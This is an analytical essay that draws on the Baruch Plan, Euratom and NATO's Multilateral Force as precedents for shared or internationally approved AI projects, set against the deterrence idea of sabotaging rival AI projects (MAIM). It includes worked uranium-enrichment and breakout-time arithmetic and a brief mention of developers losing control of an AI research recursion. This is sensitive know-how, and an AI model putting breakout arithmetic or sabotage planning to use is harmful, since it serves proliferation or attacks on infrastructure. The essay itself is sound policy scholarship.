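# Nuclear-Era Precedents for Internationally Approved AI Projects

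## Background: sensitive programs, rivals and the threat of sabotage

Dual-use technologies can serve civilian industry and weapons with the same equipment. The standard example is uranium enrichment, because the same machines can prepare uranium for power reactors or for bombs. Since 1945 governments have tried to let such work go on without frightening the states that do not control it. Some of it was done in shared programs, which several states owned, funded or operated together, and some in approved programs, which one state or company ran alone with the express permission of an international body or agreement. The precedents begin with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to put atomic energy under international ownership, and include European enrichment ventures, nuclear fuel banks, Iran's enrichment plants, the ITER fusion project and the International Space Station.

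AI has given people a new reason to study that record. Some strategists expect rivals to threaten or carry out sabotage against the most advanced AI projects. A rival here is any state, inside or outside a program, that would feel threatened if the program gave its owners a military advantage. If the strategists are right, whoever runs such a project will want to know whether sharing it, or getting international approval for it, would make rivals hold back. No shared superintelligence project exists to test this, so the older programs are the nearest thing to evidence.

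### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a deterrence regime, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

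*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument in reply to critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to behave, so they would want to act before the project was finished. They could do so because frontier AI depends on data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, laboratories with lax security, and a fragile supply chain for chips.

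The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project preemptively. Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They therefore argue that MAIM does not need a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike, and that it can work even if nobody proves who carried out the sabotage.

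What would provoke an attack? Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs with full autonomy, a large fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation. The worry is that a lead of a few months could turn into an unbridgeable one once research moves at machine speed. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology among the critical capabilities, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favors an international halt to frontier AI.)

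Rivals respond in stages, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier stages give the other side a chance to back down. They also help an attacker who does not know in advance which methods will work.

Ideas of this kind have spread beyond AI circles. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, on options that range from infiltration or cyberattack to missiles and bombs, the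 last and most dangerous resort. Stokes thinks a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. A government could therefore plan for sabotage without accepting MAIM's strongest premise, that AGI brings dominance.

The proposal leaves a gap on shared projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim their threat at *unilateral* bids for dominance, and a project in which the rival holds a seat is hard to call unilateral. They also want states to use the threat as leverage to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and ask for multilateral verification, including checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspection of data centers. But their reply does not discuss a project that several states run together or that an international body licenses.

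One passage in the paper suggests that no exemption would be automatic. According to that passage, if a state began a recursion, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, since they too would suffer if its makers lost control of the result. A rival therefore has reason to fear both domination and an accident in another state's project. Part-ownership addresses the fear of domination, but it does little about the risk of an accident unless the part-owner can stop the work.

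### Can anyone see the line?

Critics of MAIM often raise the problem of thresholds. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare an AI project with a missile launch. A launch is unmistakable and leaves the victim time to react, while AI advances in small steps, none of which seems an obvious reason to start a war. Developers might conceal their data centers or spread the work over many sites, and even a project run in the open may be hard for a foreign government to judge. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable, a judgement that would have to change for MAIM to hold.

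In MIRI's more detailed version of the objection, a state that reacts to automated AI research is reacting at the last possible moment, when a permitted use, such as autonomous software development, is only a short step from a decisive weapon. Drawing the line earlier is awkward because AI capabilities rise together. A model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers did not intend that. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can add abilities after training. The reasoning is also circular, because a state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but it cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect.

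Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line because most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals have not seemed eager to test the threshold. States can clarify a vague line through talks over time, and if talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far. The danger of sabotage would also give states a motive to accept verification that they would otherwise put off.

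This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about visibility. A government can tolerate a vague threshold if it knows roughly how far the other side has got. If it knows neither, it has to guess at both, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken escalation, though they blame the race itself rather than MAIM. Specialists have not agreed on a line either. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) split over whether red lines on autonomous research are a good idea at all. One, formerly at a frontier laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that making a line more concrete inherently moves it further from the danger it is supposed to mark.

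In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the stability of such a standoff depends on visibility, the capability to sabotage, and breakout time, by which they mean the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Rivals must be able to detect the advance and respond within that time. States can change all three factors by agreement. They could let each other monitor more, as the Treaty on Open Skies did with reconnaissance flights, or lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centers. International supervision of an AI project would matter to a rival largely because it could also improve monitoring or lengthen breakout time. A supervised project would still face an awkward requirement that Barnett and Scher identify, which is that security must be tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for rival governments to see in.

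A second way to reduce tension is to make the rival less afraid of what the owner will do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust each other here and not asking whether they could deliberately build trust. They see two large obstacles to doing so. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might have no effect once AI had made the country overwhelmingly strong. And a government that sincerely promises restraint may change its mind, or lose office, once dominance becomes achievable. The task is easier if the rival doubts that AI will bring dominance, because reassurance then only has to reduce its fear below the level at which it would risk a war.

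Patell and Guest distinguish measures that leave whoever breaks a promise worse off from measures that make the harmful option unavailable. The distinction is also useful for older programs. An international permit is mostly the first kind of measure, while a foreign partner's physical control over something the program needs to run comes closer to the second.

### What it means for a rival to accept a program

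Accounts of international projects often say that other countries "accepted" them, which can mean quite different things. A rival may join, sharing the costs and having some say in decisions. It may stay outside and tolerate a program that it would have opposed under different control. Or it may not care, because the program could never have hurt it.

A rival's indifference to a joint project can be mistaken for the project's success in preventing sabotage. Joint telescopes, for example, are not sabotaged, but this is no evidence that joint ownership protects them. A precedent bears on AI only if the rival had something to fear from the technology. A reasonable check is how the rival reacted, or would have reacted, to a single state pursuing the same technology alone.

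A rival may leave a plant standing because it lacks the means to attack or fears retaliation, even if it regards the plant as thoroughly illegitimate. That restraint is deterrence, and it may last only as long as the balance of forces. The owner of an AI project would hope for legitimation, the process by which other states come to treat a program as permissible. The better evidence of legitimation is conduct such as trading with the program, sending inspectors to it, dropping sanctions, or ending preparations to destroy it. Joining the program is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state can join in order to learn the technology or to slow it down.

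### Why a power-reactor fuel plant alarms the neighbors

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Enriched uranium is called low-enriched (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more. Modern plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which are connected in groups because each one raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly.

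Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The calculation starts from a function that assigns a value to uranium at any concentration x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the value of everything that comes out of the plant, minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

P, T and F are the masses in kilograms of the product, the depleted leftovers (or "tails") and the natural uranium feed. If the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives a sum of about 193 SWU. The other rows below are calculated the same way. The last row is for a "significant quantity", the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) term for the amount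 of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. For HEU, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of metal at 90%.

| Product | Natural uranium needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg at 4% | 9 kg | 5.3 SWU |
| 1 kg at 90% | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 20 tonnes at 4%, about a year's reload for a large reactor | 180 tonnes | 105,500 SWU |
| One significant quantity at 90% | 6.1 tonnes | 5,360 SWU |

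A plant just big enough to refuel one large reactor every year could instead make about 20 significant quantities (the third row divided by the fourth), and would use less natural uranium doing so.

Enriching uranium to 4%, the level used in reactor fuel, takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium requires about 27 kg of 4% material, which takes 143 separative work units (SWU) to produce. Enriching that material to 90% takes only 50 more SWU if the leftover uranium has the natural concentration of uranium-235, so about three quarters of the work is done by the reactor-fuel stage. If the second step also strips its leftovers down to 0.3%, the share is about two thirds. Enrichment mainly consists of removing uranium-238, and most of it has been removed by the time the uranium reaches 4%. Uranium-235 accounts for one atom in 140 in natural uranium and one in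 25 at 4%.

A stock of reactor fuel therefore shortens the time needed for breakout, which means using a civilian plant or stock to make weapons material faster than others can respond. The plant in the table would need around 18 days to produce its first significant quantity from natural uranium, but only around five days if it started with about 750 kg of stored 4% material. These are idealized figures, since operators would lose time rearranging the centrifuges and the HEU would still have to be made into a bomb. They still show why a rival may worry about a fuel plant even when its operators are honest.

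The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in any uranium-fueled reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, and a large power reactor makes roughly 200 kg a year, so reprocessing plants worry rivals much as enrichment plants do.

To manage this, states have relied mainly on safeguards, a system of accounting, measurement and inspection meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and verify its peaceful use, carries them out. Its inspectors check operators' records against their own measurements, put seals and cameras on equipment, and take samples. Their general goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of HEU or separated plutonium within about a month, which is much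 longer than five days. Inspectors also cannot stop a government that has decided to divert material. They can report it to the agency's board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but any further response is up to other states.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sets the terms on which most countries accept these inspections. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which commit under Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The remaining members commit under Article II not to acquire or build any, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as it complies with the first two articles. The text does not mention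 enrichment, so governments still argue over whether that right includes it. A member may withdraw on three months' notice.

### Five questions for every program

The same questions apply to a centrifuge plant, a fusion laboratory and a space station.

1. Who owns the program, and who operates it? A state can hold a third of the shares and never get past the door of the machine hall.
2. What can the rival see? Inspectors, resident staff and published accounts reveal different things, and a rival may trust only what its own people have looked at.
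3. What does the rival gain? Fuel, contracts or knowledge may give it a reason to keep the program alive, though knowledge can also help it to build a competing one.
4. What can it block? A vote counts for something, and so does control of a part or a service that the others cannot replace.
5. What happens if a member leaves, or if the host state, the one on whose territory the plant stands, seizes it? The partners may have every legal right on their side while the host has the machines.

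## The Baruch Plan: international ownership of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the whole technology under international control. The offer was far more ambitious than the shared programs of later decades, since no state, including the United States, would have had its own dangerous nuclear plants. The Soviet Union would not agree, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

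The idea of international ownership came from five consultants to the State Department. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee turned to David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. He worked with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and with executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. They expected to list alternatives without recommending any, but after seven weeks they agreed unanimously on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan that March and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

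### Why inspectors could not do the job alone

The obvious scheme in 1945 was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was making one. The consultants also started from this scheme, but gave it up because the technology was dual-use, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for.

Inspection would also require many people in many places. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers. Those inspectors would check people as well as instruments, and would have to know where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few good scientists would want such a job. Those who took it would fall behind the field, and might then fail to recognize a plant that used a principle they had never heard of. Any attempt to bribe or obstruct them could become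 a dispute between governments. A state that thought its neighbor was cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

The consultants wanted to keep inspection but reduce it to a task inspectors could manage. They proposed to do this by taking the dangerous activities away from competing states altogether.

### An authority that would own the dangerous half

International ownership looked feasible because atomic energy depended on uranium, the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield a bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich uranium deposits occurred only under special conditions, so an international body might plausibly survey and control them all.

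The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with slight changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enriched uranium or plutonium, and building the weapon. They therefore classed mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives as dangerous. The safe activities included medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, with some supervision, power reactors that ran on fuel unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to change as the science advanced.

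*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, with a monopoly on all dangerous atomic activities. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would also do research on bombs, so that it would be the first to learn of a new danger. States and companies could run the safe activities under license, using fuel leased from the Authority. Its engineers would inspect the licensed reactors while visiting to give technical advice. The consultants hoped that combining the two jobs would attract better people than police work, and that the visitors would notice more.

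The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a licensed reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain under international control. The Authority would pass its electricity to the host state, which could use it as it liked.

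The case for international ownership rested mainly on two arguments. The first was that it would make violations easier to detect. If a treaty lets states mine uranium for peaceful purposes, someone who discovers an unfamiliar mine must trace its ore through refineries and reactors to show that any was diverted. If only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation regardless of its owner's intent, and other states can react years before a bomb exists. The consultants called this kind of signal a "red light" and applied the same reasoning to reactors and enrichment plants. They admitted that a government might hide any one of these, but thought it could not hide the entire chain from mine to bomb. Critics of MAIM object that AI offers no comparably clear signal.

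The argument works well against hidden intentions but less well against hidden plants, because it relied on bomb programs being as enormous as they were in 1946. Barnard and colleagues noticed this weakness, remarking that the huge size and power consumption of the Oak Ridge enrichment plants was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with far less electricity.

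The second argument was about the risk that a host state would seize the Authority's plants, since a small United Nations guard could not hold off its army. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, under a plan written into the charter. If one country seized the facilities on its soil, others would have similar facilities on theirs and could keep up. The seizure would be public, and the host would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, if the Authority had kept its stocks small and hard to convert. Other states could use that time to prepare, so the host would gain little from the seizure.

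The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that, with Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the Hanford plutonium works all in the United States, other countries could rely for security only on American good intentions or on secret programs of their own. It concluded that a state that feared the Americans would feel safer only when it had similar plants inside its borders.

If the Authority collapsed, however, every major power would be left with bomb-making equipment and people trained to use it. Spreading the plants among countries would prevent a decisive lead, but it could not prevent an arms race and might well speed one up. For the Soviet Union in 1946, that was still better than an American monopoly, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which helps explain why the order of the plan's steps became so contentious.

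### Denaturing

Much of the safe category depended on denaturing, which means mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture can still fuel a reactor, but is useless or much less effective in a bomb. The isotopes are chemically alike, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them.

Some readers took this to mean that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb program, called together scientists from the project to correct them. Twelve people, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement that appeared on April 9 in a Department of State press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that denaturing would help but could not provide adequate safety by itself. A state could undo it with plants like those at Oak Ridge, but smaller. Building these and processing enough material for a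 significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it might take only months.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) go further in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about AI, and call denaturing technically impossible. This is roughly right for plutonium, since the unwanted isotopes make a bomb harder to design but do not rule one out. It is too strong for uranium, since denatured uranium is low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. With a centrifuge plant ready, however, that now takes days or weeks rather than months.

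### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. His main qualification was that Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing after Baruch stated in writing that he would disclose nothing without safeguards and agree to nothing without Congress. Baruch brought in bankers as advisers and refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him, partly to stay free to disagree in public.

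Baruch kept the Authority and its ownership of the most dangerous activities, but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. The consultants had explained how other states would be warned of a violation and had left the response to those states. Baruch's main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for specified offenses, such as possessing a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this punishment might include atomic attack. Baruch also proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council, any of whom can normally veto its decisions, should not be able to use the veto to protect a violator.

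The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations the year before, so it resented the clause. Yet several Americans, including Acheson, thought the clause would achieve nothing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace argued publicly in September 1946 that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, up to declaring war, and no United Nations vote could stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that Baruch had fixed on a point of no strategic importance and had oversold it to the American public so much that he could hardly retreat.

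The veto mattered to the Soviet government because it expected to be outvoted, and membership in a control body would be worth little if it could not block decisions. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international control body would in practice probably be American.

### Who would go first

The American plan was to be carried out in stages. The Authority would begin with a worldwide survey of uranium, which would bring foreign personnel into the Soviet Union early. The United States would hand over its know-how, then its plants, then its bomb materials, and only at the end its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or at any particular date.

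The consultants believed they could leave the sequence of the transition to the diplomats. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the sequence might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. They also reassured American readers that if the arrangement broke down at any point in the transition, the United States would be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons, a prospect that could worry Soviet readers.

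Zaidi and Dafoe describe the result as a hidden American veto. The United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process before giving up anything important. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world, and was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both of its cards before the United States decided whether to continue.

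Surveyors would also have learned the locations of Soviet military and industrial sites. Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) that the Soviet Union relied on keeping those locations secret to protect itself from atomic attack. It had reason to fear one. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting it. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

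The United States did not attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a war-weary public, the likelihood that Soviet forces would overrun Europe in response, and a general belief that the American lead was safe. They add that Washington knew very little about the Soviet program, and that credible news of its progress might have prompted a war. If they are right, American ignorance helped keep the peace, and the survey would have ended that ignorance. Inspection would have eased American fears of a secret Soviet bomb while increasing the risk of the first strike that the Soviets feared.

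### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19, 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would study how to ensure compliance, but the proposal contained no working system of international inspection, so the United States would have given up its bombs with only a promise that other states would not build them.

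The Americans wanted the Soviet Union opened to inspection before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviets wanted the bombs eliminated first. In July, Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. That autumn, a committee of scientists reported that it saw no technical reason to think control impossible, but this did not resolve the dispute over which step should come first.

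Baruch, with Truman's support, then insisted on a vote. On December 30, 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that followed the main lines of his plan. The majority could not put it into force because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch then resigned. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote.

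### The Soviet proposals of 1947

The talks continued, and on June 11, 1947, Gromyko put forward a more substantial proposal. An International Control Commission with its own inspectors would periodically visit every declared uranium mine and nuclear plant, weigh and analyze materials, and check the accounts. If it suspected a violation, it could open a special investigation and recommend action to the Security Council. States would keep their plants and could do any peaceful research they wished. In reply to questions, the Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection, arguing that it would amount to management.

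| | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | First Soviet plan, June 1946 | Second Soviet plan, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns or manages them | States keep them | States keep them |
| Checking | Authority runs dangerous plants, licenses and inspects the rest | National laws, with a committee to study compliance | Periodic international inspection, plus special investigations |
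| American bombs | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months | Banned before inspection begins |
| Veto over punishment | No | Yes | Security Council decides |

Goldschmidt wrote to Paris the next day that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The majority never treated the proposals as a basis for discussion, and rejected them in April 1948 by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt helped to draft the reasons, which were that the scheme would not prevent the diversion of material, could not find secret plants and had no prompt means of enforcement. The drafters also called it "completely unrealistic" to expect states to renounce atomic weapons without any assurance that everyone else would be stopped from making them.

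Looking back in 1986, Goldschmidt found it ironic that 127 countries without nuclear weapons had by then joined the NPT, which, like the Soviet plan, relies on inspecting plants that stay in national hands. He thought the arguments he had helped write against the Soviet plan in 1948 would have ruled out the NPT as well. The Soviet plan was stricter in one respect, because its inspectors would have visited uranium mines, which the treaty's inspectors did not.

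The comparison is limited because the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their bombs, while the 1947 plan required the United States to give up its weapons first. The NPT's safeguards apply mainly to countries that had decided, often under a superpower's protection, to do without the bomb. They have never had to assure one great power with nuclear weapons that another had none. The treaty shows that governments will accept much less than the consultants thought necessary, but mostly where failure would not leave them exposed to their chief rival.

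### Bad terms, or a decision already taken?

Stalin may have refused because the terms were bad. He would have had to disclose first and trust a body full of American allies while the United States kept its bombs. Or he may have already decided to get a bomb, in which case he would have refused better terms too.

Some evidence on this comes from cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which the historian David Holloway discusses in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). On October 12, 1946, Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Just over two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov then attacked the Baruch Plan in a speech at the General Assembly, and on November 7 he reported to Stalin that the Americans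 were criticizing the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved this two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of general arms reductions, since the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

The Soviet Union therefore accepted inspection, on paper, because it was losing the argument by staying silent. In the exchanges that Holloway describes, neither man asks what American concession would justify stopping work on the bomb. This suggests, but does not prove, that Stalin had already decided. Most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, when the talks were going badly, and they deal with speeches and draft resolutions. If Stalin considered a bargain, he might not have discussed it in them.

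The timing of the Soviet bomb project is stronger evidence that no terms could have stopped Stalin. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. But a leader who hoped for an agreement and doubted that he would get one might have done the same, so the order is not proof. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The recollection is late, published in a book by Gromyko's son, and its second claim may weaken the first. If Stalin's determination rested partly on his belief that the Americans would keep their weapons, then the terms did matter, and nobody offered him any that would have tested that belief.

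### Would other terms have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin wanted the bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. American officials thought they needed the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and they expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948, Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran had used up the wartime goodwill. By mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and that one case is not enough to determine which of these causes was necessary.

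Individual terms are easier to test. If Wallace was right, Baruch could have dropped his clause on the veto without any military disadvantage, and doing so would have removed the most public Soviet objection. But the plan would still have begun with the survey and had the United States give up its bombs last.

A larger concession would have been to replace international ownership with inspection, as the Soviet Union proposed in 1947. Inspection would have been less intrusive, but it would still have revealed the locations of mines and plants. The West also did not believe that occasional visits would catch a determined cheat.

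The Authority might instead have built early plants on Soviet soil. That would have given Stalin more than promises and brought forward the balance the consultants wanted. But it would also have given him the know-how his engineers were trying to copy, and Congress was unlikely to allow it. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain.

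The remaining term, the order of steps, was the only one that concerned the main Soviet grievance. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, and Goldschmidt argues that it could not have hidden a significant number from an accounting. It could therefore have destroyed them early and proved it, while keeping the plants and skills to make more. This was probably the best offer available, but the Americans would have lost their counterweight to the Soviet army, and there is no sign that Stalin would have stopped his own program in return.

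The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have made a difference go well beyond the plan's terms, and include Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, rough equality in nuclear and conventional forces, and a successful American strike on the Soviet program. Goldschmidt also does not believe that the two powers would have renounced the bomb in 1948. But he thinks that serious talks on the 1947 proposals might have led, before the hydrogen bomb arrived, to a treaty under which only two countries had nuclear weapons, and only a few of them.

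## Euratom and NATO's Multilateral Force: one shared program accepted, one refused

The Baruch Plan invited the Soviet Union to take part, but over the next two decades Western governments designed shared nuclear programs among themselves. Moscow had to decide whether to accept them. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has supervised its members' civilian nuclear materials since 1958. The Multilateral Force (MLF), which the United States proposed to its NATO allies in 1960, would have put nuclear missiles on ships with crews from several countries. Moscow feared that either program could lead to a West German bomb. It opposed Euratom for a decade, then accepted it subject to IAEA checks. It rejected every version of the MLF, which the United States abandoned in 1966.

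Two of the diplomats who worked on the compromise left accounts of it. Roland Timerbaev, who was on the Soviet side, wrote *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), and George Bunn, who was on the American side, wrote *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). Because they represented opposing sides, their agreement about what happened deserves more trust than their praise for a compromise they both helped make.

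### What Euratom owned

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom treaty in Rome on March 25, 1957. Article 1 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (1957) gives the Community the task of helping nuclear industries to grow quickly. Article 2 lists eight duties, two of which are supervising nuclear material and owning some of it.

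Under the treaty's chapter on supplies, a Supply Agency has an option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the member states, and only it may conclude supply contracts, whether the seller is inside or outside the Community. So in principle a member could not quietly buy uranium abroad on its own, though the treaty allows exceptions.

Euratom came closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in its ownership of nuclear material. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. But Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other rules. The holder also bears any gain or loss in its value. National law decides who owns everything else, including the plants. Euratom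 owned the material but, unlike the authority the report proposed in 1946, did not own or run the plants that handled it.

Euratom's inspectors had more substantial powers. The consolidated treaty's safeguards chapter gives them access at all times to all places, data and people they need to do the job. The Commission, the Community's executive, consults a state only before an inspector's first assignment there. If someone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order enforcing the inspection, and the president must rule within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get approval afterwards. Penalties for a company range from a warning to placing it under outside management for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material.

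Euratom's inspectors have a narrower task than these powers suggest. They check that material is used as its holder declared, and they may not discriminate between uses. Article 84 also exempts material for defense once a state begins specially processing it for that purpose. Inspectors could catch a company lying about where its plutonium went, but the safeguards chapter did not forbid a member government to build a bomb. France tested its first bomb in 1960 as a member in good standing.

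### Moscow's objections and the 1958 agreement

The Soviet government began its campaign against Euratom before the treaty existed. In July 1956 it declared that Euratom would serve Western military blocs and lift restrictions on atomic energy in West Germany, which could then produce its own weapons. It proposed an all-European organization instead. In March 1957, nine days before the signing in Rome, it warned that nuclear weapons in West German hands would make the population there the target of a retaliatory strike. According to Timerbaev, officials in Moscow knew that their counterproposals had no chance.

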